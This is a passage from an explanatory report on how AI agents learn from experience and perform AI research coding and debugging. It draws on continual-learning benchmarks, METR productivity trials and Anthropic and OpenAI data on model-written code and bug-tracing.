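Several groups have now run the last test described in the opening section, which checks whether an agent improves as it works through a series of related cases. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six such series, on software engineering, radio signals, disease outbreaks, database queries, sales forecasts and poker. Two or three experts in each field checked that the cases were realistic and that experience with early ones should help with later ones.

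In the database series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews with deliberately obscure names. For example, a column called "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified. Prices are in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the agent learned becomes false. All of these details are specific to this database, and the agent can discover them through exploratory queries. It may run up to 15 for each question and scores more the fewer it uses.

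To separate learning from ability, Asawa and colleagues ran every system twice, once with its history and once starting afresh on each case. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the history brought:

gain = (average score with history − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

A system that averages 0.40 without history and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, gains 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25 percent. The table shows eight of the twelve systems tested.

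| How the system kept its experience | Model | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which compacts long sessions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in the window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Full history in the window | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
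| Notes that the model wrote for itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes that the model wrote for itself | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both did better with their raw history than with their own notes. This fits Patel's and Lee's examples, where knowledge got lost when somebody shortened it. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems in general. Their results don't quite support that, since Mem0 and full history came out level with GPT-5.4, and the margins of error in that comparison are six to nine points.

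The averages also combine very different results across subjects. The best system improved clearly on sales forecasts and radio signals, but on the disease studies, the software project and poker, it did about as well without its history as with it. The lack of improvement on software is surprising because, of these subjects, it is the closest to AI research and the one in which models are strongest. Agents also tended to stick to early beliefs after feedback had shown them to be wrong.

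The leaderboard lists no human scores, so it is hard to say whether a gain of 25 percent is low compared with what a person would manage. Each series has tens of cases, far fewer than an employee sees in six months. None of the systems changed its weights, so the benchmark can't be used to tell whether doing so would have worked better.

Later work suggests that how an agent writes and files its notes makes a large difference. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) reports that an agent passed 39 percent of tasks on the drift CLBench benchmark without memory and 70 percent with it. Letting the system test its notes against the real environment before saving them helped further. In one example, an agent without memory failed after seven queries, an agent with untested notes passed after nine, and an agent with tested notes passed after two.

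Keeping all of an agent's notes in one store can make it worse at some tasks. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* that an instruction learned from one type of code repair made agents worse at other types. Storing notes separately for each type raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816 in one comparison. In 27 further series, an agent with separate stores beat an agent with a single store by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so the single store did slightly worse than no updates.

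Models usually do better with some memory than with none. *SCLATE* (2026) compares ten combinations of scaffold and memory system across ten models, and every memory system scored higher than the same scaffold without one. But adding a separate memory product to a scaffold's built-in notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

How much an agent improves also depends on whether the tasks have anything in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task series in coding, web research and language reasoning, one designed so that later tasks could reuse partial solutions, evidence or methods from earlier ones, and one without planned overlap. Good and bad memory designs were hard to tell apart on the series without planned overlap, where gains were often small and memory sometimes made the agents perform worse. A low score on an ordinary series may therefore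 mean that the tasks offered little to learn.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, had agents build predictive machine learning models for 32 tasks, such as forecasting traffic or electricity use. Each task followed an earlier one in the same series, and the agents had 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from task to task, while the other started each task without them. The agents could submit many solutions but never saw the test scores.

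Qin and colleagues scored the search as well as the final result. They averaged the score of an agent's best solution so far over the whole half hour. An agent that finds a solution worth 80 points after 3 minutes and never improves on it gets 72, and one that finds the same solution after 15 minutes gets 40. The table shows how much keeping experience changed the score, in points out of 100.

| Agent | First solution | Search over the half hour | Final result |
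|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience helped agents reach a good solution sooner, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better solutions. A quarter of the way through, agents with experience led by an average of 24 points, but by the deadline their lead had shrunk to 1.2. Most of the gain came from a better start. Kimi K3, for example, had its first working solution 9 minutes earlier when it kept its files. Once Qin and colleagues adjusted for the time and quality of the first solution, no agent searched better with experience than without it.

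Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once. When they repeated those for GPT-5.6 Sol three times, its search gain varied by up to 7.1 points, more than its average gain. The smaller numbers in the table could therefore be due to chance, but those for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are too large to dismiss as chance.

They also tried passing on only short cards in which the agents summarised earlier experiments. The cards included the evidence for each lesson and the conditions under which it should hold. Some agents got cards from related tasks and others from unrelated ones. Related cards improved the first solutions of three of the four agents tested but slowed their search, and the final results hardly changed or got worse. In one run, very specific cards kept Sonnet 4.6 working on a weaker type of model.

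In these tasks, experience saved time but taught agents little that they couldn't rediscover within half an hour. It improved the final results of stronger models less than those of weaker models from the same company, perhaps because the stronger ones already did well without it. Experience should help more when each attempt takes days, because rediscovering things would then take too long. Qin and colleagues name ten-hour jobs as a next step. Their experiments didn't test judgement that takes months to form, because nothing in their tasks took months to turn out right or wrong.

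### Learning by changing the weights

If notes lose too much, a developer can train the experience into the model. The oldest obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network suddenly loses old abilities as it learns something new. A network spreads each ability over many weights, and each weight serves many abilities. Training on new examples shifts the weights to reduce errors on those examples. The new examples don't measure the effect on other abilities, so the model can learn a lab's file formats and get worse at French. Transformer reports that researchers first saw this in tiny networks over 35 years ago, and that some evidence suggests larger language models forget more.

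Developers have partial remedies that work well enough for commercial use. They can mix old training data with the new, so that training detects and corrects damage to old abilities. They can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Google lets customers adjust its Gemini models this way. Transformer compares the result to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a few recipes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

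*CLaaS* (2026) directly compares weight updates with in-context learning. Its system saves an agent's past attempts and trains on them repeatedly while the agent stays in use. On the one adversarial task tested, changing the weights carried over better to new cases and caused less forgetting than keeping the experience in context. Reusing the saved attempts was essential. The result shows that weight updates can outperform in-context learning, but one task in a four-page paper is a small basis for conclusions about research work.

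Google researchers have proposed designs that would build on-the-job learning into the model. Their Titans design has a small memory module that changes its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. A Nested Learning model forgot less than standard models on several benchmarks, but it had at most about a billion weights, and the tests did not cover learning new skills in real use. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the design probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

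The other obstacle is the amount of data. Training changes a model's weights in tiny steps and needs a great many examples, so a session that would teach a person plenty barely changes a model. Patel's example of a product where weight updates do work is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers as they type. It handles more than 400 million requests a day and keeps learning from them which suggestions people accept. A developer who saw 1,000 suggestions a day would produce 125,000 examples in six months, less than a three-thousandth of what Cursor collects in one day.

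Cursor gets around the data shortage by training one model on all its users' data. This improves the model's general skill at predicting what programmers accept, but does not teach it how a particular lab's code fits together. Patel had seen no product whose model weights learned different things for different users.

He considers on-policy self-distillation a promising way to learn more from less. The idea is to train a model without the session in its window to behave like the same model with it:

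1. An agent works through a long session, and its window fills with corrections, failed attempts and facts about the lab.
2. The developer makes two copies of the model with the same weights. The copy that keeps the session in its window is the teacher, and the copy without it is the student.
3. The student answers a task from the lab, one token at a time. "On-policy" means that the training uses the student's own attempts, whereas ordinary training uses finished examples.
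4. At each token, the developer compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to the possible next tokens.
5. Training adjusts the student's weights to narrow the difference, and the process repeats on other tasks.

Suppose the student is writing the settings file for the 20 percent mixture and gives the entry "0.20" a probability of 90 percent. The teacher, whose context window includes the discovery that the program counts documents, gives "0.20" a probability of 5 percent and favours "0.12". Training makes the student less likely to write "0.20" at that token and leaves its predictions unchanged where the two copies agree.

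Patel sees two advantages over reinforcement learning. Nobody has to score the result, which matters when no program can check the work's value. And the student gets a correction at every token, while reinforcement learning often gives one score for a long attempt. He also thinks this method beats training the model to reproduce the session word for word, because people don't get better at a job by memorising transcripts of it. A known weakness is that after the student's first mistake, the rest of its answer builds on text the teacher would never have written. One proposed fix is to have the teacher rewrite the answer from that point.

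Self-distillation can pass on only what the teacher learned from its context, which was often little in Asawa and colleagues' tests. If the teacher has an outdated belief, training will store it in the weights, where nobody can find and delete it as they could a line in a file. Self-distillation would ease the shortage of working memory, but it wouldn't make an agent notice more during the session. Its use for learning on the job is still a proposal, and Patel offers no test of it on workplace records.

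His idea of "dreaming" is more speculative, as he says himself. A model would build simulations of its workplace and practise in them, so it would need less real experience. The precedent is EfficientZero, a program that simulates dozens of games for each real move and learns an Atari game from two hours of play. A workplace is far harder to simulate than a video game. Machine learning work may be easier to simulate than most, because an agent can practise by training small models and get real results. But it can't practise the large runs that show which small-scale results hold up.

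A lab could also retrain a model at intervals on its own records. For example, the blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* describes how Anthropic might gather successful Claude Code sessions and use them in training a new model every month. The post describes the idea as sensible but doesn't count it as continual learning. The startup Trajectory already sells retraining on a customer's data, but this kind of monthly retraining is a proposal. Retraining at intervals has a practical advantage over changing a model all the time, because the lab can test each version before anyone uses it. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety test results may no longer hold for a model that keeps learning after release.

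A large lab has plenty of records of everyday work to train on. Judgement about which small-scale results will hold at full scale, however, comes from large runs, and a lab can afford only a few of those. If it does ten a year, that is almost no data for current training methods, but those ten cases and the small experiments that came before them might fit in a context window.

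## Writing code in one lab's codebase

Of the five research tasks, writing code gives the fastest feedback and leaves the fullest records, so a frozen model has the best chance of doing it without months in the lab. AI companies have also handed this task over to models more completely than the others. But code that works can still be wrong for the codebase it goes into.

### What goes into a code change

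In the running example, the task is to double the share of code while keeping the total amount of text the same. The mixing program counts documents, and code files are longer than the others. If someone changes only the code share in the settings file to 0.20, the program runs without an error but produces text that is about 31 percent code by tokens. If the program also stops after a fixed number of documents, the total amount of text grows by about 8 percent.

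An agent could avoid both mistakes by reading the mixing program before changing the setting. This requires a habit of checking what settings do, but no experience in the lab. Other parts of the change depend more on that experience.

| Part of the change | In the example | Main kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The code itself | Sampling text from several sources in fixed proportions | General skill |
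| The request | Whether "20 percent" means tokens or documents | Written, or discoverable by asking |
| Conventions | Where settings go, and which tests and notes a change needs | Written in guidelines, or discoverable from existing code |
| Hidden dependencies | The stopping rule, or a script that still expects 10 percent | Discoverable by searching and running the code |
| The reviewer's expectations | Which checks a colleague wants before the team pays for a run | Partly discoverable from past reviews, partly accumulated judgement |

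Only the last row clearly involves accumulated judgement. A reviewer who has maintained the mixing program for two years may reject a quick fix because a similar one spoiled later experiments.

### METR's trial of 2025

People who know a codebase well should gain the least from a tool without that knowledge. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, covers 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had high standards for contributions.

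Each developer listed real issues from the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue. Developers had to define each issue before the coin flip, so they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting one job into several. They completed 246 issues, averaging two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

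Becker and colleagues measured the change in working time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers expected AI to reduce the time an issue took by 24 percent, but issues took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that the AI lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the repository, the project's code and its history. The others were the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of the code, unreliable AI output, and over-optimism, which may have led developers to use AI when it didn't help. The study doesn't show how much of the 19 percent slowdown came from each.

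The evidence for unwritten knowledge consists of remarks by the developers. One said the AI acted like a new contributor and made its edits in the wrong places. Another said his team knew what data the code would have to handle, and so knew why one odd line had to stay for the sake of older versions, but he found this very hard to explain to the model. On the other hand, one developer said Cursor found a helper function in their own project that they hadn't known existed.

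The evidence for familiarity is a little firmer. Developers rated in advance how familiar they were with each type of task, and AI slowed them down more on the types they knew best. Becker and colleagues called this moderate evidence and warned that their subgroups were too small for firm conclusions. The result also doesn't show that the AI lacked local knowledge, because an expert who can fix a bug in ten minutes has little time to save even with a perfect assistant.

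In early tests on some of the same projects, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and working alone often got the core of an issue right but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's formatting rules. Experience on the project would help with these requirements, but most are conventions that an agent can also learn by reading the guidelines or neighbouring code.

### What changed by 2026

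The 19 percent figure applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, some newer and smaller than those in the first trial.

| Group | Change in working time with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
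| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later ranges include zero, and METR considers the new data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably made this worse. Developers also found it hard to report their time when they worked on something else while an agent was running.

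Most of these problems hide the tasks and people that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the table shows. It also calls the data very weak evidence of how much the speedup has grown. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. The update is better evidence that these models speed developers up than of how much they do.

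The ten returning developers matter most here because they had known their projects for years. If their advantage over the AI were enough to make the tools useless, it should have done so in both trials. The tools seem to have changed more than the developers did. Agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can search a repository and run its tests, spread among open-source developers during 2025. But the developers had also had more practice with AI, and the trial can't separate the effect of that practice from the effect of the newer tools.

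### Whose hours a time horizon counts

METR's other well-known measure, the 50 percent time horizon, compares models with people who are new to the code. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR gives agents and people the same self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time people needed.

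The contractors METR times on its tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, but little or no experience with the code in the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises treating a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do eight hours of an established employee's ordinary work. METR (2026) adds that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster than its contractors.

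When METR gave contractors five issues from one of its own repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. Anthropic quotes a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. At METR's ratios, a maintainer could do 12 hours of a contractor's work in 40 minutes to 2 hours 24 minutes. This conversion is based on only five issues, and it would exaggerate the gap for METR's usual tasks, which need little knowledge of a codebase. But it shows why a long time horizon doesn't mean a model can match a maintainer in the maintainer's own repository.

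Because the horizon is measured against people with little context, it can serve as the comparison with a strong newcomer from the opening section. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take an able newcomer 12 hours but does worse than a veteran in the veteran's repository, missing local knowledge becomes a more likely explanation for the gap.

Ability can still explain some of the gap. METR scores its tasks with a program, and it found that agents did substantially worse when the scoring covered the overall quality of their work. A change that passes every test may still lack things a reviewer on any project would expect from a new contributor, such as readable code.

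### What Anthropic's staff delegated in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. The company's best models at the time were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and felt 50 percent more productive, but most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to reply.

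People delegated work that was easy to check, separate from the rest of a project, or boring. They also delegated simple work in areas they knew little about. One engineer who didn't know the version-control program Git well let Claude handle it. In such cases, Claude's general skill made up for a gap in the person's knowledge.

They kept high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that needed taste or knowledge of the organisation. One person said the "cold start problem" was probably the biggest obstacle to delegation. Claude began each session without much of what this person knew about how the team's code worked, and the person found it quicker to do the job than to perfect a prompt. The obstacle here was the time and effort of writing the knowledge down, rather than an inability to put it into words.

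### Instruction files

Developers try to explain the codebase once by putting an instruction file in the repository. A coding agent reads this file, often named AGENTS.md, when it starts work. The file might list the commands that run the tests, the formatting rules and a warning that the mixing program counts documents. If the file takes two hours to write and saves ten minutes of explanation per task, developers recover the time after 12 tasks.

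The file's writer could easily list the conventions that METR's early agents missed. Odd lines that protect older versions are harder to cover, because somebody would have to think of each one and add an entry for it. This is another case of Collins's mismatched salience. If the file repeats what an agent would have found by searching, it adds length and cost but no knowledge.

To find out whether a file of local facts about a codebase helps, a tester could run one agent on the same issues with the file, without it, and with general advice of the same length. The general advice is a control, because any extra instructions might make an agent more careful. If only the file helps, its local facts made the difference. The project's maintainers should also judge the changes, because automatic tests miss much of what a reviewer wants.

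The memory experiments described earlier give no clear prediction. Notes helped agents in several of them, but past experience did little for software work in Asawa and colleagues' tests. An instruction file should help most with facts that are short, stable and not visible in the code.

### How much of its own code Claude writes

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

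This is strong evidence that a model can write code that fits a large private codebase without first working in it for months as a person would. It would be weaker evidence about other labs if Claude's training had covered Anthropic's code. The 80 percent also measures only who wrote the lines, and an engineer who knows the codebase may have specified much of what the code does.

Anthropic says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be very wrong.

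Anthropic's staff don't fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than the company's human-written code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. The company expects it to be better within a year. Anthropic, which sells Claude, also reports that Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions on the most open-ended coding problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session succeeded.

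One of Anthropic's examples suggests that a frozen model sometimes has an advantage over people in local knowledge. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. An agent can read the relevant code for each fix without first having to learn that part of the codebase, as a person would.

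### What eight times as much code means for research

Code is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. METR's Thomas Kwa used a standard economic model to estimate the difference. It treats research output Y as a product of code C and all other work N, where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

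If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, total output rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa set β at one half, roughly the middle of the guesses from people he asked, which gives a factor of about 2.83. He then changed the assumptions.

| Assumption | Output per researcher compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Simplest model | 2.83 times |
| Code can replace other work more easily, or less easily | 2.75 to 2.91 times |
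| AI speeds up unimportant code more than critical code | 2.33 to 2.66 times |
| As in the row above, and AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.84 to 2.08 times |

The figure for wordiness comes from METR's 2025 trial, where ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, but he says it could be too high because researchers may be writing code that is barely useful, or writing more because it has become fun. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

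The result depends heavily on β. In the simplest model, the factor falls to about 1.9 if coding took 30 percent of researchers' time and rises to about 4.3 if it took 70 percent. Kwa's estimate covers only researchers' output, but progress in AI also depends on computing power. He thinks this is probably why Anthropic estimated the speedup of its overall progress in April 2026 at well below twofold.

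### Whether the user's knowledge still matters

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it.

Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task at hand on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A session counted as a verified success if the user seemed to get what they wanted and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met this standard 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users in the middle of the scale or above. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4 percent of novices' sessions and 15 percent of experts' still met it. These figures compare sessions of the same kind, month,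 subject and estimated value.

Formal training in programming mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other jobs. Anthropic concludes that understanding the problem matters more than knowing how to code.

The ratings don't show how much of a user's expertise is specific to one codebase. Anthropic's example of an expert request shows deep knowledge of the codebase, but users can also earn higher ratings for general knowledge of a subject. The method is also partly circular, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. A user who gets good results may flounder less, and so look more expert.

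Still, most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. Experts were not far ahead of intermediates, as they should have been if success depended on judgement built up over years. A working grasp of the problem seems to have been enough for most sessions, and a newcomer can often get that by reading and asking questions. However, Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the code, so a design that caused trouble a year later would still count as a success.

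### From writing to reviewing

When Claude writes most of the code, people use their local knowledge mainly to instruct it and check its work. In the 2025 survey, one staff member estimated that their job had shifted by more than 70 percent towards reviewing and revising code. By 2026, Anthropic described human review as a new bottleneck. An engineer who used to review colleagues' code for half an hour a day would need four hours to review eight times as much at the same pace.

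Part of the bottleneck is therefore the volume of code to review, which is unrelated to local knowledge. If volume were the whole problem, any competent reviewer could relieve it, including another copy of the model. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change. The company later calculated that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Its engineers had written that code and missed the bugs, so experience with the codebase didn't guarantee finding them. The calculation doesn't show why the checks would have missed the other two thirds, or how many harmless changes Claude would have flagged.

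Some problems needed an experienced reviewer. A security engineer in the 2025 survey described a solution by Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way" and compared it to a proposal from a talented junior engineer. This judgement may be mostly general, since an experienced security engineer from another company might also have spotted the danger.

People who review an agent's work may also lose the knowledge that reviewing requires. Several of Anthropic's staff said they used to learn how a system worked while debugging it by hand, because they read code and documents that turned out to be unrelated to the fault. They now learn less this way. A company could end up with fewer people who know its codebase well enough to notice what an agent has missed.

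In the running example, the reviewer sees one changed line, where 0.10 is now 0.20. The line matches the request, and the tests pass. A colleague who once worked on the mixing program might ask whether the number refers to tokens or documents. A reviewing agent that opens the program, instead of reading only the changed line, might ask too. If nobody asks, the team trains the model and has to work backwards from a score of 380.

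## Finding out why a training run fails

The job that produced the 380 finished normally and without an error message, which makes the problem harder to investigate than a crash. The only clue is that an earlier model did better.

### Visible and silent failures

A visible failure stops the program or produces an error message, as when a job runs out of memory or cannot find a file. The message usually points to a place in the code, and an engineer or an agent can test a repair by running the program again.

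In a silent failure, the code runs to the end but the model is worse than it should be. Only somebody who knows how good it should be will notice. If this had been the team's first small model, 380 might have looked ordinary, and nobody would have searched for a cause. A fault can also cancel out an improvement. If a new idea gained 30 problems and a bug in the same change lost 30, the score would stay at 410 and the team would probably drop a good idea. Faults can cause surprisingly high scores too.

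Silent failures are also slower to trace than crashes. Suppose an upgrade changes 64 settings, and one of them makes jobs crash within a minute. An engineer can restore the old values of half the settings, see whether the crash goes away, and keep halving the list of possible causes. Because 2^6 = 64, this takes six tests, or about six minutes.

Now suppose the bad setting lowers a benchmark score instead. Each test means training a small model, which might take six hours, and chance can make a harmless setting look harmful. If each comparison gives the wrong answer one time in five, the probability that all six are right is:

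0.8^6 ≈ 0.26

Repeating each run makes wrong answers rarer but uses more computing time, so knowing in advance which settings to suspect helps far more with a silent failure than with a crash.

### Where the expected number comes from

Researchers follow training by watching the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. They can calculate some of the values to expect. Before training, a model that chooses among 50,000 possible tokens should do about as well as blind guessing, which gives a loss of ln(50,000), or about 10.8. If the log starts at 14, something is wrong with the set-up. This check relies on general skill and works in any lab.

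Published baselines, the scores other groups report for similar models, are also available to everyone. A frozen model may have them in its weights or find them by searching. But scores depend on details such as the wording of the benchmark's instructions, so baselines often give only a wide range. If published models of this size solve between 300 and 450 of the problems, a score of 380 looks fine.

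The lab's own logs give a narrower range. If the team has trained the old recipe eight times and scored between 398 and 421, a score of 380 stands out. This local knowledge is written down, so an agent with access to the logs can read it in seconds, as could a new engineer who knew where to look.

An experienced researcher remembers details that the logs leave out. She may recall that two of the eight runs used an older version of the benchmark, or that a similar drop last spring went away when someone replaced a faulty data file. The Glasgow physicists in Collins's sapphire study needed both a number to aim for and advice based on this kind of experience.

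Experienced researchers may have less of this knowledge in future if agents do most of the debugging, as some Anthropic staff feared in the 2025 survey. One employee Anthropic quoted in 2026 described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing.

### Tracing the 30 lost problems

The table shows one possible investigation of the 380, with invented results that fit the mixing program described earlier. That program counts documents, even though code files are nearly twice as long as the others.

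| Question | Check | Result | Knowledge that narrows the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 380 unusually low? | Look up earlier runs of the old recipe | They scored 398 to 421, so yes | Written local knowledge |
| Did the benchmark change? | Score the old model again today | 409, so no | General skill, or a colleague's answer |
| Did the model train on the intended text? | Count the tokens from each source | 31 percent code, not 20; the old model had 17 percent, not 10 | Discoverable, or written if anyone had documented it |
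| Is the new code text sound? | Count duplicate files | Very few | Discoverable |
| Does the intended mixture restore the score? | Enter 0.12, keep the total text the same, train twice | 403 and 411, so yes | General skill |
| Would 31 percent code also hurt a large model? | No cheap check exists | Unknown | Accumulated judgement |

By token count, the old recipe already contained 17 percent code, so the new one, at 31 percent, nearly doubled it. The 380 may be a sound measurement of a mixture the team didn't mean to test. The program did what its writer intended, but the team described its recipes incorrectly. The team therefore also has to correct every log entry that gives a share of code.

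A colleague who has worked on the mixing program would probably count the tokens first. An agent that has never seen the lab might do every check in the table's order, but rescoring a model and counting tokens or files are quick, so experience would save it perhaps an hour. Both would still have to retrain the model. If each check meant training a large model for a week, checking the wrong cause first would waste that week and a lot of compute. Experience in debugging is therefore worth more when a wrong guess wastes more time and compute.

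An agent has to think of counting the tokens, but that takes the same general habit of checking settings that writing the change required.

### A crash in tens of thousands of jobs

Anthropic describes how Claude traced a failure in the company's own systems, where a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer pointed Claude to the incident while it was still happening and gave it little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs and tested the environment settings, which are values that a program reads from its surroundings when it starts, one at a time.

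A single obscure debugging flag, a setting that engineers use to look for faults, caused the crash. Claude took about two hours to reproduce the crash reliably with the flag and confirm a fix. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days, which would make Claude 8 to 12 times as fast, assuming eight-hour days. But the figure for people is an estimate, and nobody timed a person on the same problem.

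Claude seems to have needed very little knowledge of Anthropic's systems in advance. The decisive fact was local knowledge, but Claude could discover it by experiment. Each test had a clear result, because the run either crashed or didn't, and the upgrade was a place to start looking. An engineer with years of experience might have known the flag and suspected it sooner. Her experience could also have misled her, because she would be unlikely to suspect a flag that had caused no trouble before the upgrade.

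The case shows that a frozen model can find out why a training run fails without months in the lab, but not how often it succeeds. Anthropic chose it to illustrate its most open-ended class of coding problems, and does not describe any incidents in which Claude spent two hours on the wrong setting. The 76 percent success rate for that class covers many kinds of work besides debugging.

### Why unfamiliar code slowed people more

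Claude's 800 fixes in April 2026 also addressed visible failures, in this case API errors, which occur when one program's request to another goes wrong. Systems can count these automatically, so the thousandfold reduction in errors is easier to trust than most claims about productivity.

At about 230 working days a year, the estimate of four years for one person comes to 920 days, or a little over one day per fix. The repair may change only a few lines, but much of the day would go into understanding code that somebody else wrote.

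An agent can read a file in seconds and look up an exact line whenever it needs to. A person who works through 800 bugs gets faster if the bugs share a pattern or are in the same part of the system. If the bugs are scattered, what she learns about one file helps little with the next, and an agent loses little by forgetting each file.

This work therefore favoured reading over experience. A veteran would have been faster than the engineer in the estimate in the parts of the system she knew, but few people know every place where 800 bugs might be. The four-year figure is also a guess about work that nobody would have done, since Anthropic lists the project among jobs its staff would otherwise have skipped, such as long-postponed cleaning up. An engineer supervised the work, so the result doesn't show that Claude would have chosen this class of errors or judged every repair correctly by itself.

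### Problems that took OpenAI's teams more than a day

OpenAI published a system card, a report on tests of a model's abilities and safety, with GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model from late 2025. One of the tests, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, consists of 20 real problems from the company's research and engineering. Each took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve and delayed a major project by at least a day. Some affected the outcome of large training runs or the launch of a model.

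The model gets the code and run records in a sealed-off computing environment, and has to find and explain the cause of a problem. OpenAI grades one attempt at a time. Its examples are unexpected drops in performance, odd training measurements and subtle bugs in the code. All of these can be silent failures, and the fall from 410 to 380 would be a small example of an unexpected drop in performance.

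OpenAI later added a second test, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation. It uses 41 real bugs from research experiments that took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. The table shows how both tests appear in four system cards.

| System card | OpenAI-Proof Q&A, 20 problems | Research debugging, 41 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, late 2025 | Level with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Not included |
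| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 5.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex, the best of three models | 50.5% for GPT-5.5 (median) |
| GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | Dropped | Clear improvement on GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not included | 78.05% |

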